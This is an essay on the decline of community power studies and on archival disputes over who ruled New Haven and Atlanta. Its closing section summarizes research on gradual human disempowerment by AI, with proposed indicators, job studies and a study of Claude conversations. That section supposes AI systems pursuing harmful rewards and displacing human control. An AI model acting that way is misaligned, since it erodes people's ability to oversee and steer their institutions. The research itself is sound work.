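The political scientist Paul Peterson opened *City Limits* (1981) by writing that his own field, urban politics, "must struggle to gain representation on professional panels", that the number of courses had peaked, and that graduate students were losing interest. Dennis Judd, who had studied cities since the 1960s, rejected much of Peterson's explanation in *Everything is Always Going to Hell* (2005) but agreed that urban politics had been on the edge of political science for some time.

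### How far the field fell

Peterson and Judd were writing about urban politics as a whole, of which community power was only one part. The numbers on the decline also cover the whole field, and most of them describe a period long after the debate. Hochschild (2008), in *Clarence N. Stone and the Study of Urban Politics*, reported that the Urban Politics section of the American Political Science Association had 467 members at its peak in 1992 and 346 in 2006, a fall of about a quarter. Any member of the association could join a section for a small fee, so membership is a reasonable sign of interest. The Comparative Politics section was almost the same size as the Urban Politics section in 1989 but had 1,594 members by 2006.

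These figures cannot date the end of the community power debate, because the section peaked years after the debate had gone quiet. They do suggest that urban politics never recovered the place it had held in the 1960s. But according to the political scientists Marion Orr and Valerie Johnson, whom Hochschild cites, only a tiny fraction of articles in the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's main journal, have ever been about urban politics. The community power debate was prominent because of who took part and what seemed to be at stake, rather than its share of the journal.

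Citations are better evidence of isolation. *Is Urban Politics a Black Hole?* (Sapotichne, Jones and Wolfe 2007) analyzed which journals cited which and found the comparison apt, because ideas from urban politics did not reach the rest of political science and outside ideas rarely got in. But the paper measured the exchange of ideas between fields, not the number of community power studies. Judd attributed the isolation partly to political science's lack of a specialized urban journal, which meant that most urban research appeared in multidisciplinary journals that other political scientists overlooked.

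Other disciplines remained interested in cities. By 2006 the urban section of the American Sociological Association had 725 members, up from about 550 several years earlier, and urban geography was also growing. Hochschild concluded that the lack of interest was specific to the study of power or politics in cities. Her evidence included a search of ten political science journals from 1995 to 2007, in which "city" appeared together with "political power" 184 times, with "culture" 405 times and with "economy" 455 times. She put little weight on the totals, and a word search is a crude measure of an article's subject.

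The best evidence on when the debate itself faded comes from its participants. Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research*, recalled that Hunter's findings "seemed dead and buried by the early 1970s". Work on how to study power continued for longer, which is partly why accounts give such different dates for the end.

### What continued

Some researchers continued to study community power but changed their method. In 1967 the sociologist Terry Clark argued that his colleagues had been asking the wrong questions. As Rice reports the argument, Clark wanted to know who governs, but also where, when and with what effects. Researchers would ask what kinds of cities have concentrated power, under what conditions, and what their governments do differently, rather than whether Hunter or Dahl was right about American cities.

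Clark's 1968 study compared 51 cities. In each city, interviewers questioned people in the same eleven positions, such as the editor of the main newspaper and the head of the largest union, about the same four issues. Clark counted how many people took part in each decision and how much the participants overlapped between issues. Contrary to his expectation, cities with more dispersed power spent more money, including on urban renewal. Eleven interviews per city provided less detail than Dahl had gathered in New Haven, but Clark accepted this so that he could compare cities.

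Aiken found an easier way to compare communities. He used published studies of 31 communities to build a scale of how widely power was spread, and related each community's score to its participation in four federal self-help programs. But any bias in the original studies carried over into the scale.

Meanwhile, some sociologists kept looking for elites. Domhoff cites two studies that used the reputational method both in American cities and abroad, and found business leaders less prominent in the foreign cities. This is evidence that the method does not find a business elite everywhere it is used. Other researchers later applied it to national leaders in Norway, Australia and the United States.

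Interest in the concept of power lasted even longer. Lukes published his book in 1974, after many of the city studies were finished, and philosophers and social theorists with no interest in urban renewal still argue about it. *The faces of power revisited* (2021) returned to parts of the community power debate that it describes as forgotten or misread.

By the 1990s, the subject had split. According to *Rational Choice and Community Power Structures*, a 1995 article, political theorists had made the concept of power so general that it was very hard to investigate, while urban scholars had turned to more manageable problems. Few people still combined theorizing about power with studying cities, as Hunter and Dahl had.

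### An argument that both sides thought they had won

One explanation for the decline is that the argument over methods had reached a dead end. Ricci described one version of this impasse in 1971. In a simpler version, neither side had a method that the other would accept, so a graduate student studying who ran Cleveland could expect half the field to reject the answer, whatever it was.

This probably did discourage people, but methodological disputes do not usually end a field. Hochschild points out that comparative politics had a similar dispute between scholars who studied one country in depth and those who compared many countries on a few measures. Comparative politics grew anyway. Clark and Aiken had also shown how to get around part of the impasse by comparing many cities, but their example did not bring political scientists back. In 1982, Rice thought scholars might never agree on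 the best way to measure power but should carry on regardless.

The pluralists may also have left because they thought they had won, and by 1968 many observers agreed. If they considered the question answered, they had little reason to study another twenty cities. Dahl went on to compare democracy in different countries, Wolfinger became a leading expert on who votes, and Polsby wrote about Congress. Domhoff, on the losing side, had more reason to continue studying community power, and he did.

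Still, many pluralists had thought they were winning since about 1961, and the debate was busiest over the next ten years. As late as 1980, Polsby thought the case needed restating and published a revised edition of *Community Power and Political Theory*. The belief that they had won better explains why leading pluralists did not start new studies than why younger scholars chose other subjects.

The explanations that the debate ended in an impasse and that it ended in a victory can both be true. According to *Rational Choice and Community Power Structures*, it ended "with each side believing they had won", which could easily happen because the two sides had not agreed on a test. Pluralists had passed the test of open decisions, but their opponents thought they had shown that this test could not settle the debate.

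In 2006, fifty years after Mills published *The Power Elite*, the political science association made power the theme of its annual meeting. Domhoff complained that, apart from the presidential address and one panel, there was "nary a word" about Mills or Hunter, and he concluded that only the pluralists had been heard. One would expect so little discussion of Mills and Hunter if the discipline thought the pluralists had won, but also if most people at the meeting had never read either of them.

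### A question that was too narrow

In *Community Power Studies*, Clarence Stone attributes the decline to both sides' narrow view of power as control, or "power over", in which one group gets its way against another. Pluralists could show that a small elite did not control New Haven, and their critics could show that its poorer residents had little voice. Both findings could be true, so each side kept proving its own point without refuting the other's.

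Stone thought community power researchers had neglected "power to", the ability of people to do together what none of them could do alone. For example, a mayor who wants to rebuild a run-down business district can condemn land and apply for federal grants but cannot make anyone build an office tower. Bankers can finance the tower but cannot condemn the land. If they work together, there may be no dispute for a researcher to study and no obvious winner. But the city can now rebuild its downtown, while no similar partnership exists to repair its slums.

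In the 1980s Stone and others developed this idea into the study of urban regimes, the informal arrangements through which officials and private interests govern together. If political scientists had left mainly because the old question was too narrow, this better one should have brought some of them back. Urban scholars did take up regimes and argued about them for at least fifteen years. Stone had published the theory in the discipline's leading journals, and his *Regime Politics* (1989) won an award from the political science association. But Judd found that scholars outside the urban field mostly did not know the theory. He thought it should have worked well for national politics, where private money also matters, but he knew of nobody who had applied it there.

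Stone therefore explains why the old argument became repetitive, but not why the discipline lacked interest in the new one. The question was also just as narrow in 1961 as in 1975, yet scholars produced hundreds of publications on it.

### Vietnam, the riots and the call for relevance

Another explanation is that politics made the field unpleasant or irrelevant. The discipline's mood certainly changed. In September 1967, political scientists opposed to the Vietnam War helped form the Caucus for a New Political Science at the American Political Science Association's annual meeting in Chicago. They objected that the association and its journal avoided the war, race and poverty.

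Dahl, the association's president that year, gave his presidential address at the same meeting. He argued that the best size for a democracy in which citizens take part might be a city of about 50,000 to 200,000 people. So in 1967 local democracy was still important enough to be the subject of the discipline's main annual speech.

Two years later the president was David Easton, who had helped launch behavioralism. In "The New Revolution in Political Science" (1969) he described a "post-behavioral" movement whose battle cries were "relevance and action". He asked why pluralist accounts of democracy had failed to anticipate the demands that Americans began to make in the 1960s. He found that between 1958 and 1968 the *American Political Science Review* had published three articles on the urban crisis, four on racial conflict and one on poverty.

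During the same years, the *Review* published some of the central articles of the community power debate, including Dahl's test for a ruling elite and both of Bachrach and Baratz's essays. Easton's count therefore showed that while scholars argued for more than a decade about who ran American cities, they wrote very little in the discipline's main journal about those cities' problems.

Stone and Whelan, in *Through A Glass Darkly*, think that pluralism lost its usefulness for the same reason. They write that it "bore the strong markings of a passive 1950s", and they criticize Dahl for assuming that New Haven's main groups shared basic beliefs, so that conflict would stay small and shift from issue to issue. The riots and the racial divide did not fit this picture, and neither did *The Urban Villagers* (1962), in which the sociologist Herbert Gans described how urban renewal destroyed a working-class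 neighborhood in Boston. Gans found that the planners and the residents saw the world in radically different ways, and Stone and Whelan complain that pluralists never used his work.

But if events had simply discredited pluralism, its opponents should have gained. Urban scholars did become more critical, while the rest of the discipline mostly kept pluralism as its account of American politics. Easton's call for relevance should also have helped community power studies, because few subjects had more to do with poverty and race than who ran the cities. Judd, who began graduate school in 1965, remembered that most older work on cities seemed "quaint and irrelevant" to his generation, but he made an exception for the community power studies and the debates over elitism and pluralism.

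Political feeling at first drew people to the study of cities. Beginning in 1970, Judd helped run an urban studies program at Washington University in St. Louis that had 120 undergraduate majors at its height. But these newcomers wanted to save the cities, and people who want better housing soon may not care much who got their way on a renewal plan in 1957. Politics probably changed the questions scholars asked about cities before it drove anyone away.

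Judd thought that ideology later drove people away, because it had become "hopelessly entangled" with scholarship and advocacy. He described a conference panel in about 1990 at which Bryan Jones, an expert on urban politics, announced that he was leaving the field for good. Jones said that people in it had no intellectual tolerance and let their politics interfere with research. He later became a leading scholar of American public policy.

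Jones also wrote the citation study with two colleagues, and they put most of the blame for the field's isolation on the "stunted solipsism" of urban scholars. His own experience may have influenced that judgment, but it does not affect the citation data.

These stories come too late to explain the decline of community power studies. The debate had been over for years by 1990, and Judd's other example of intolerance is from a 2005 conference that he missed and heard about from people who were there. Stone and Whelan thought he might have overstated the effect of his generation's liberalism. The insults of the 1960s came early enough to have contributed, but the field was producing the most work then, and there is little sign that anyone left because of them.

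Judd also thought that urban scholars split from the rest of the discipline in the 1960s, as the discipline turned to behavioralism. This may be true of the people who came to study poverty or housing, but it does not fit community power. Dahl, Polsby and Wolfinger were behavioralists themselves and thought the New Haven study showed what behavioral methods could do.

### Cities with little to decide

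Peterson's own theory provides a different reason to lose interest. In *City Limits* he argued that a city's options are narrow whoever runs it:

1. A city cannot control who or what crosses its borders. Firms and well-paid workers can move away, and poor people can move in.
2. If a city taxes firms and richer residents heavily to help the poor, some of those who pay will leave, and more people who need help may come.
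3. The city then has less money for everything, including help for the poor.
4. Any sensible government will therefore avoid much redistribution and try to attract investment.

Peterson concluded that the "primary interest of cities" was maintaining and improving their economic productivity. He divided local policies into three kinds. Developmental policies, such as a new port or highway, strengthen the economy. Redistributive policies help poorer residents at the expense of the better-off. Allocational policies, such as garbage collection and most policing, are roughly neutral.

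This let him neatly reconcile the two sides. Hunter had found businessmen in charge because he studied development, where a city's residents share an interest and are willing to let business lead. Dahl's competing groups fought mostly over allocation, which has little effect on the city's economy. And a city could ignore its poor without anyone suppressing their demands, because redistribution was a job for the federal government.

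If Peterson was right, a study of who governs a city can reveal very little about what the city will do. John Walton had already moved in this direction in 1967, when he wrote that researchers should study a community's ties to the outside, such as absentee ownership of local factories. In 1975 New York City nearly went bankrupt, and the state created a control board to supervise its finances. According to Stone and Whelan, the crisis ended the idea that city politics was independent of the economy.

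However, New York's crisis could have revived the community power debate. A board that included business executives had gained authority over an elected government's budget, which was fairly close to what the elitists had claimed. Scholars interested in this mostly turned to political economy instead, and asked what a capitalist economy requires of governments in general.

Federal money had a similarly mixed effect. Federal and foundation grants paid for most of the work of New Haven's redevelopment agency, which answered to Mayor Lee but not to the board of aldermen. The grants changed who had power inside New Haven by letting the mayor act without the aldermen, which is a reason to study local power more closely. But a researcher could also take the reliance on grants to mean that the important decisions came from Washington.

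*Can Cities Escape Political Isolation* (The American Prospect, 2001) describes how federal aid to central cities fell after the late 1970s. If cities' dependence on Washington had been the main reason scholars stayed away from community power studies, interest should have returned as aid fell. It did not, though Peterson could answer that cities with less federal money had to try even harder to please investors.

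The growth of suburbs also made the city a less obvious unit of study. *City Bound* (Danielson and Lewis 1996) argued that central cities no longer dominated their metropolitan areas, but that political scientists still focused on them. By then, a study of who governed New Haven would have left out much of the New Haven area.

Peterson's book probably didn't end community power research, since he was already lamenting the field's decline in the preface when he published it in 1981. The explanation he gave there had little to do with mobile capital. He thought urban scholars had done well after the war, when they asked who had power and in what sense cities were democratic, but had then split into specialists in transportation, housing and the like, whom he called "feudal barons".

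Domhoff also overstates the effect of public-choice theories like Peterson's. Peterson's theory may have discouraged a revival of community power research, but it came too late to cause the decline. In *The Shortcomings of Rival Urban Theories*, Domhoff says that this research "more or less disappeared" once public-choice theory came along. Public-choice theory treats residents as shoppers who choose among towns, so it leaves little room for an elite. But Judd recalled that urban scholars dismissed public-choice theorists, often derisively, from the 1960s onward, and Domhoff himself thought that Hunter's work had seemed dead by the early 1970s.

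Peterson's argument was also open to challenge. Domhoff notes that citizens often oppose growth and vote against paying for stadiums and convention centers. Jones, who left the field partly because of how its members treated their opponents, disagreed with Peterson on this point. In 1989 he called it "the blooper of the decade" to claim that the politics of development were quiet and rational.

### New data and new careers

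In the fall of 1965, Robert Lineberry and Edmund Fowler, two graduate students at the University of North Carolina, took a seminar together and decided to write a paper. Lineberry and Fowler (1982) recalled that a 1963 article on state spending and a book on city politics had interested them, and that they liked the idea of a quantitative study of what city governments produce. Their teacher advised them to send the paper to the *American Political Science Review*. Before they had finished revising it, the journal published a paper by Wolfinger and a colleague on much the same topic.

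"Reformism and Public Policies in American Cities," published in the *American Political Science Review* in 1967, compared 200 cities and found that those with reformed governments, such as ones with professional city managers, tended to tax and spend less. The comparison relied largely on published statistics. A reputational or decisional study of one city took months of interviewing, and a critic could still say that the city was unusual.

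The research question changed along with the method. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *City Politics and Public Policy*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson wrote in 1968 that scholars had learned "a great deal about who governs" but surprisingly little about what difference it makes. Wilson turned from city politics to crime and policing. His complaint was close to Clark's, but Clark wanted to study the effects of power as well as who had it, while many who took up policy analysis stopped studying power altogether.

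National surveys also drew political scientists away from community studies. From 1962 a consortium based at the University of Michigan distributed survey data to universities, so a scholar in Oregon or Georgia could study voting without raising money for interviews. M. Kent Jennings, who had found pluralism in Atlanta, directed a national survey of high school seniors and their parents in 1965 and spent much of his career on how people acquire their political views.

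The evidence on funding is thinner. The federal antipoverty agency paid for a research institute at the University of Wisconsin in 1966, and such funding favored researchers who could say whether a program worked. But showing that funders turned away from community power would require records of rejected proposals. Universities' budgets certainly mattered. Judd's program in St. Louis, like others, closed during the cuts of the 1970s. Established departments saw it as a rival for scarce money and, in his view, had every reason to "strangle" it. Afterward, anyone who wanted to study cities needed a job in a regular department, where colleagues expected work that interested other political scientists.

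Domhoff scorns the research that replaced fieldwork, in which scholars run government statistics through regressions "without having to leave our offices". He has a point, because census tables don't record informal contact with officials. But the new methods addressed a weakness of the old debate. Lineberry and Fowler could use data from 200 cities to tell whether a pattern was common, which neither Hunter nor Dahl could do.

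### How much weight ideology can bear

Most of these explanations support one another. The impasse over methods gave scholars a reason to leave the field, and new data made it easier to study other topics. Pluralists who thought the question of community power was settled trained few students to pursue it, and the students who chose to study cities out of political conviction wanted to work on poverty and housing.

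Peterson and Stone disagree about whether it matters much who runs a city. Peterson argued that it matters little, because economic competition pushes every government toward similar policies. Stone argued that the partnership between officials and business determines which problems the city takes up. If Peterson was right, scholars were sensible to move on, but if Stone was right, they gave up a good subject because they had studied it badly.

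Political disagreement can explain some of the decline. It made scholars less able to agree on what would count as an answer, and after 1970 it helped to separate urban scholars from colleagues who did not share their commitments. But it was probably not the main cause, because the turn to policy and national data was under way by 1965, before the Caucus existed and four years before Easton's address. The same disagreement had also made the subject exciting originally.

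Community power studies also declined in sociology, even though radicals gained ground there after 1968 and many sociologists already believed that elites ran American towns. Domhoff and some others continued, mostly with studies of national power, but most sociologists stopped asking who ran particular towns. If the studies had declined because pluralists controlled political science, or because political scientists disliked radical conclusions, sociologists should have kept producing them in large numbers. Causes that affected both disciplines, such as the cost of fieldwork, the argument over methods and the appeal of large data sets, explain the decline better than a political quarrel within political science.

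## Did later evidence settle the dispute?

In 1975 Dahl let his opponent Domhoff read transcripts of the interviews behind *Who Governs?*. Domhoff also interviewed planners and business leaders who had taken part in New Haven's urban renewal, searched the files of Yale administrators, and read the minutes of the Chamber of Commerce. He published his reanalysis in 1978. The papers of Mayor Lee and of Edward Logue, who ran the redevelopment program, became available in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and Domhoff used them to extend his account.

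Domhoff concluded that Dahl was wrong on every important point. In his view, the city's social and business elites overlapped, business leaders wanted urban renewal and influenced it, Yale was essential to it, and a downtown power structure existed. Domhoff had argued for this side of the debate since the 1960s, so his conclusions need more checking than the documents he quotes.

### Business and the mayor

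Dahl had written that Lee had to coax and bargain endlessly to win business support for redevelopment. But business leaders had already been interested in rebuilding the city for more than a decade. In 1941 the City Plan Commission, led by a telephone company executive, hired Maurice Rotival, a French planner who taught at Yale. His 1943 report proposed replacing the slums of Oak Street, a poor neighborhood between the university and its medical school, with institutions. A year later Douglas Orr, an architect whose clients included Yale, the hospital and the telephone company, recommended using this "higher priced land" for something other than low-rent housing. According to Domhoff, the city's first renewal project carried out Orr's proposals.

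Dahl gave these plans little weight because nothing came of them until Lee took office in 1954. Domhoff blames the delay on the federal and state governments. Congress did not make the federal program attractive to developers until 1954, Connecticut's highest court had yet to rule on whether urban renewal was constitutional, and the city wanted the state to pay for a highway into downtown. On November 24, 1953, after Lee's election but before he became mayor, the state highway commissioner agreed to build the road.

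The Chamber's minutes are the best evidence of what its leaders wanted. A week after the 1953 election, they decided to ask Lee for a meeting and urge him to start the program. Five of them explained the program to him over lunch on November 19 and promised to do anything possible "to get a steam shovel starting work". The minutes are more reliable on this point than Lee's recollections in 1957, when he hoped to run for higher office and had reason to claim credit for the program.

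Dahl's own transcripts support the same conclusion. Lee had told him how hard it was to find a chairman for his Citizens Action Commission, and Dahl took this as a sign of business reluctance. But Logue told Dahl that the Chamber's leaders were "very anxious" to start a commission of their own. Eugene Rostow, a Yale law professor who advised Lee, said the mayor's side had deliberately kept the Chamber from taking over.

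So Dahl was probably wrong that the Chamber's leaders were reluctant. But Rostow's remark also supports Dahl, because it suggests that the Chamber wanted to run the program and Lee did not let it. Domhoff concedes that the minutes do not prove that the Chamber caused the program. He also agrees that Lee and Logue did difficult work that the businessmen could not do themselves, such as holding the downtown project together when property owners fought over the best sites.

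Lee's career can also be read in two ways. He worked for the Chamber from 1939 to 1942 and then handled Yale's public relations until he became mayor. Domhoff thinks that Lee was "carrying water" for his former employers, but the same experience would have taught an independent politician how to get what he wanted from them.

The transcripts on the rebuilding of Church Street, the main downtown street, are more awkward for Dahl. He credited Logue with drawing the project's bold boundaries on a map late one night. But Logue had told Dahl that officers of the First New Haven National Bank sent him back to Lee to say they were interested only if the city did the project right. Harold Grabino, a lawyer on the redevelopment staff, told one of Dahl's assistants that the bank was "at the top of the power structure", and the assistant noted, "Sounds like a quote from Hunter."

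Grabino also reported that the city generally meant to lease land in the project, but would let the bank buy its site because the bank wanted to own it. The bank and the city wanted different things and the bank got its way, which is the kind of evidence Dahl had asked for in 1958, though it is only one concession on one site. The size of the project is weaker evidence of the bank's power, because Lee and Logue may have welcomed a larger project. They had turned to a modest plan only after an ambitious private scheme fell through.

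### Yale and Senator Bush

Yale mattered partly because a federal rule kept a city from getting its renewal contract until a private institution had made a firm bid for the land. Yale's president, A. Whitney Griswold, told Dahl that the Oak Street project would have "died aborning" without the university as the original bidder. City officials had first met with Yale about the area in October 1951, two years before Lee's election.

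Yale then lost the auction after it stopped bidding at $1,150,000, and other developers built the apartments. Six months later Griswold told Dahl that Yale had "won two-thirds of the battle anyway", because someone would put up decent housing near the campus. Domhoff takes this to show that a powerful institution can get what it wants while losing a particular decision. He may be right, but Griswold had reason to play down a defeat. Domhoff's reading is also open to Merelman's complaint about the neo-elitists, that if even a defeat can be a sign of power, it is hard to say what would be a sign of weakness.

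Yale also had a connection in Washington through Prescott Bush, a Yale trustee who became a Republican senator from Connecticut in 1952 and joined the committee that oversaw urban renewal. Lee's and Logue's papers contain many letters to and from Bush about getting federal approval for Church Street. Ralph Taylor, the city's redevelopment director, admitted to Dahl that the project was a "perversion" of the federal program's purpose, because it had little to do with clearing slums. He said that the city had turned to Bush to get it approved, and that the senator was "most helpful".

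Domhoff tried to separate Bush's influence from Lee's by comparing states. Through 1972, federal renewal commitments came to $175 per person in Connecticut ($132 excluding New Haven), $110 in Massachusetts and $70 in New York. If Lee's talent were the whole explanation for New Haven's grants, the rest of Connecticut should not have done so well.

This is a reasonable test, but Bush left the Senate in January 1963, so the figures include nine years without him. Other Connecticut cities may also have learned from New Haven's success. Taylor's story doesn't clearly favor Domhoff either. He described Lee's staff taking Bush to lunch and printing publications for him alone, which resembles Dahl's account of a mayor who got things done by persuading people whose help he needed.

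### How the pluralists answered

Some of the argument was about who belonged to the elite. Dahl had compared 231 families who attended New Haven's debutante balls with 238 business leaders and found only 24 people on both lists. Domhoff instead defined the upper class by membership in three social clubs, and found that 43 percent of Dahl's business leaders belonged to at least one.

Domhoff says that Dahl, in a 1979 review of Domhoff's book, accused him of excluding Jews and Italians. Domhoff replied that the clubs had excluded them. He also says that Dahl relied on a draft by Polsby, who changed it before publishing it in 1980. Domhoff was a party to this dispute and writes about it angrily, calling Polsby Dahl's "hatchet man".

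Domhoff was right that the clubs had discriminated and he had not. But many of the smaller bankers and property owners on Dahl's list were Jewish or Italian, so the overlap between the list and the clubs depends on whether they count as business leaders. Domhoff thought they did not, and when he kept only the people on the list who also belonged to his own network of large firms, the share in the clubs rose from 43 to 70 percent. Even the higher figure does not show that club members decided anything.

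Domhoff was less convincing on the public schools. Dahl had found that business leaders took no part in school decisions. Domhoff replied that they controlled the schools through the Board of Finance, which prepared the budget and consisted mostly of businessmen. But the mayor appointed the board, and its members' occupations do not show whether they controlled the mayor or did what he wanted.

Pluralists defended Dahl's account of New Haven in different ways. Douglas Rae, a Yale political scientist, published a history of the city in 2003. According to Domhoff, Rae deplored how urban renewal had given land to Yale and business and pushed poor people out of their neighborhoods, but still thought Dahl had described the process correctly.

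### Stone in Atlanta

Clarence Stone's work on Atlanta is easier to trust, because Stone was a political scientist who used the pluralists' own method. He reconstructed decisions about urban renewal in a 1976 book, and *Regime Politics* (1989) continued the story into the 1980s. Like Hunter, he found that downtown business leaders had the most influence over the city's agenda. But the black leaders in Hunter's study had been outside the main circle of power, and by the mid-1980s, Stone wrote, black politicians held the mayor's office and two-thirds of the council. Stone therefore described a partnership between black officials and white businessmen. Officials had votes and legal authority, while business dominated the civic networks that people in Atlanta usually had to go through for credit, donations or expert advice.

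Domhoff considers Stone's books a vindication of Hunter. They largely vindicate him on the leading role of business, but not on his picture of a few men passing policies down to officials. In Stone's account of Atlanta, elected officials had bargaining power, and the partnership with business could not have lasted without them.

The two men also disagree about how to describe the arrangement. Stone emphasizes the partners' power to get things done together. Domhoff objects that this understates the alliance's power over the people who lost their homes, who were not partners. He cites San Francisco, where developers began to negotiate over affordable housing only after residents had held up their projects with lawsuits, demonstrations and ballot measures.

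Jennings's 1964 study of Atlanta had already caused a similar disagreement. Polsby used it as evidence against Hunter, while Domhoff thinks it showed Hunter was mostly right.

### The pluralists who moved

In 1976 Dahl and Lindblom added a preface to a new edition of *Politics, Economics and Welfare*. They admitted they had been wrong in 1953 to expect Americans to accept what was valid in socialism, and called for "major structural reforms". They also wrote that businessmen played a role in politics "qualitatively different from that of any interest group", and that it was a serious error to describe American politics as a competition among interest groups without accounting for this.

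In *Who Governs?* Dahl had called New Haven's business leaders "simply one of the many groups" whose members now and then influenced officials. He could have defended both statements, since one was about a single city's government and the other about market societies in general. But if businessmen have a special position in every market economy, they should have had one in New Haven too.

Lindblom explained this "privileged position" in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, companies make many decisions that matter to the public, such as where to build and how many people to hire. A government can forbid some of these choices, but it usually can't order a company to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials who want to stay in office therefore pay close attention to what business needs, often before anyone lobbies them. Lindblom also thought that business usually kept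 "grand issues" off the political agenda, including the distribution of wealth and the private enterprise system itself.

This was close to what Bachrach and Baratz had argued, with a clearer explanation of how it happens. It also offers a solution to Dahl's old puzzle. New Haven's rich businessmen may have taken so little part in its politics because they didn't need to. Lindblom, whom Stone and Whelan call a "recovering pluralist", ended by writing that the large private corporation "fits oddly into democratic theory and vision".

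Dahl moved more cautiously. In *Dilemmas of Pluralist Democracy* (1982) he wrote that independent organizations, which he thought democracy needed, might also make injustices last longer and distort the public agenda. He argued that a decentralized socialist economy could be just as pluralist as a capitalist one.

In 1983 Manley argued that these changes had undone the original theory, and called the two versions "pluralism I" and "pluralism II". Pluralists had never said all groups were equal, but Manley thought the theory needed at least a rough balance among them. If business was as privileged as Dahl and Lindblom now said, there was no such balance, and a theory of elites or classes would fit the facts better. He also found Dahl and Lindblom's program inconsistent, because they wanted major reforms but expected to get them in small steps through the institutions they considered defective.

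Dahl and Lindblom each replied, and Manley answered them in *Pluralism and Class* (1983). In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale* (1984), Dahl complained that "pluralist theory" had become "a strange melange of ideas", many of which hostile critics had added. He pointed out that in 1953 he and Lindblom had used "pluralism" in a simpler sense, to mean a society with many different organizations that were largely independent of one another.

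Under this definition, the contradiction Manley saw disappears, because a country can have thousands of independent organizations and still have one group that is much stronger than the rest. But *Who Governs?* was famous for the bolder claim that business was just one influence among several, and Manley was right that this conflicts with the privileged position Lindblom attributed to business. Krouse similarly thought that Dahl's later views on participation broke more sharply with his early work than Dahl admitted.

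Manley wanted to replace pluralism with Marxist class analysis, but his theory was hard to test. He allowed that a capitalist state might regulate companies, or even take them over, when their behavior endangered the system. Even a law that business hated would therefore not be evidence against his theory.

### What the archives could not decide

By the 1980s, the two sides could have moved closer together on the facts. New Haven's leading businessmen had wanted urban renewal before Lee did much about it, and Atlanta's had been at the center of power for decades. The two sides could still dispute how much of New Haven's program depended on Lee. Researchers could study this by comparing New Haven with cities that had equally eager chambers of commerce but less capable mayors.

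The disagreement about what counts as power was harder to resolve, and the new evidence from New Haven made it worse. Dahl's test required a conflict of preferences, so the better Domhoff showed that the Chamber, Yale and Lee had agreed from the start, the less their success could show about which of them would have prevailed if they had disagreed.

The city pushed residents out of Oak Street, and some Church Street shopkeepers first learned from the newspaper that they would have to move. The alliance had power over these people, but their losses do not show who led it.

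Domhoff concluded that the bank and Yale "ruled" in New Haven, meaning they set the goals and got the benefits, while Lee and Logue "governed", meaning they worked out the details and carried them through. Dahl had looked mainly at who started proposals and who got them adopted. Someone could accept every document Domhoff found and still side with Dahl, as Rae apparently did about much of the story.

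## How is the loss of human influence to AI being measured, and who disputes it?

Hunter and Dahl asked which people held power over others. Some AI researchers now ask whether people in general are losing influence to AI systems, and how to tell.

### The gradual disempowerment hypothesis

Most accounts of an AI catastrophe describe a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, described a slower loss that would not require any AI system to seek power. Their argument has six steps:

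1. Economies, governments and cultures currently give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also influence them simply because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
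5. Trouble spreads between systems, for example when companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to shape laws.
6. Eventually people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

A government that depends on workers' taxes has a reason to keep workers productive and reasonably content, even if it cares little about them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

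They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might grow richer while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, so growth in gross domestic product (GDP) could hide the loss. In the absolute case, people might be unable to afford food, land or energy even in a wealthy economy.

### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggested indicators for each system:

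- **Economic:** labor's share of GDP; AI's share, counted separately from labor and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make; and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.
- **Cultural:** how much widely consumed content AI produces, how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are, and how well the systems can persuade people or invent ideologies.
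- **Political:** the complexity of laws, as a sign of whether people can still understand them; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces; and whether democratic procedures still affect what governments do.

They admitted that researchers often lack an outside reference point for judging how well a system serves people. They also left open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. Laws were complicated long before AI, for example, so a longer tax code would be weak evidence that people are losing influence to it.

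Economists have long measured labor's share of GDP, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. The fraction of corporate decisions that AI systems make is much harder to measure, because companies would have to record who decided what and let outsiders see the records. Newer evidence is better on two related matters, employment and people's conversations with AI.

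### Jobs and pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, after adjusting for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most. The two results can both be right, because if firms hire fewer 23-year-olds but keep their older staff, total employment in an occupation may barely change. Edlich and Slok ranked occupations by how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, rather than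 by which tasks AI could perform in theory.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers thought AI might be responsible, but said that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might also have contributed (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

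The timing of the fall in white-collar employment does little to show whether AI or interest rates caused it. The fall began in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT but also about a year after the Federal Reserve began raising rates. Job postings are better evidence. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But those industries may have hired unusually many beginners during the boom.

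Even a proven effect on jobs would be only indirect evidence about influence, since a graduate who cannot find work can still vote. Jobs bear on influence through bargaining power. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should aim for full employment instead of compensating people with cash, because workers with several offers can demand better conditions. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that people who live on government payments depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

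### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI's influence on individual users, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

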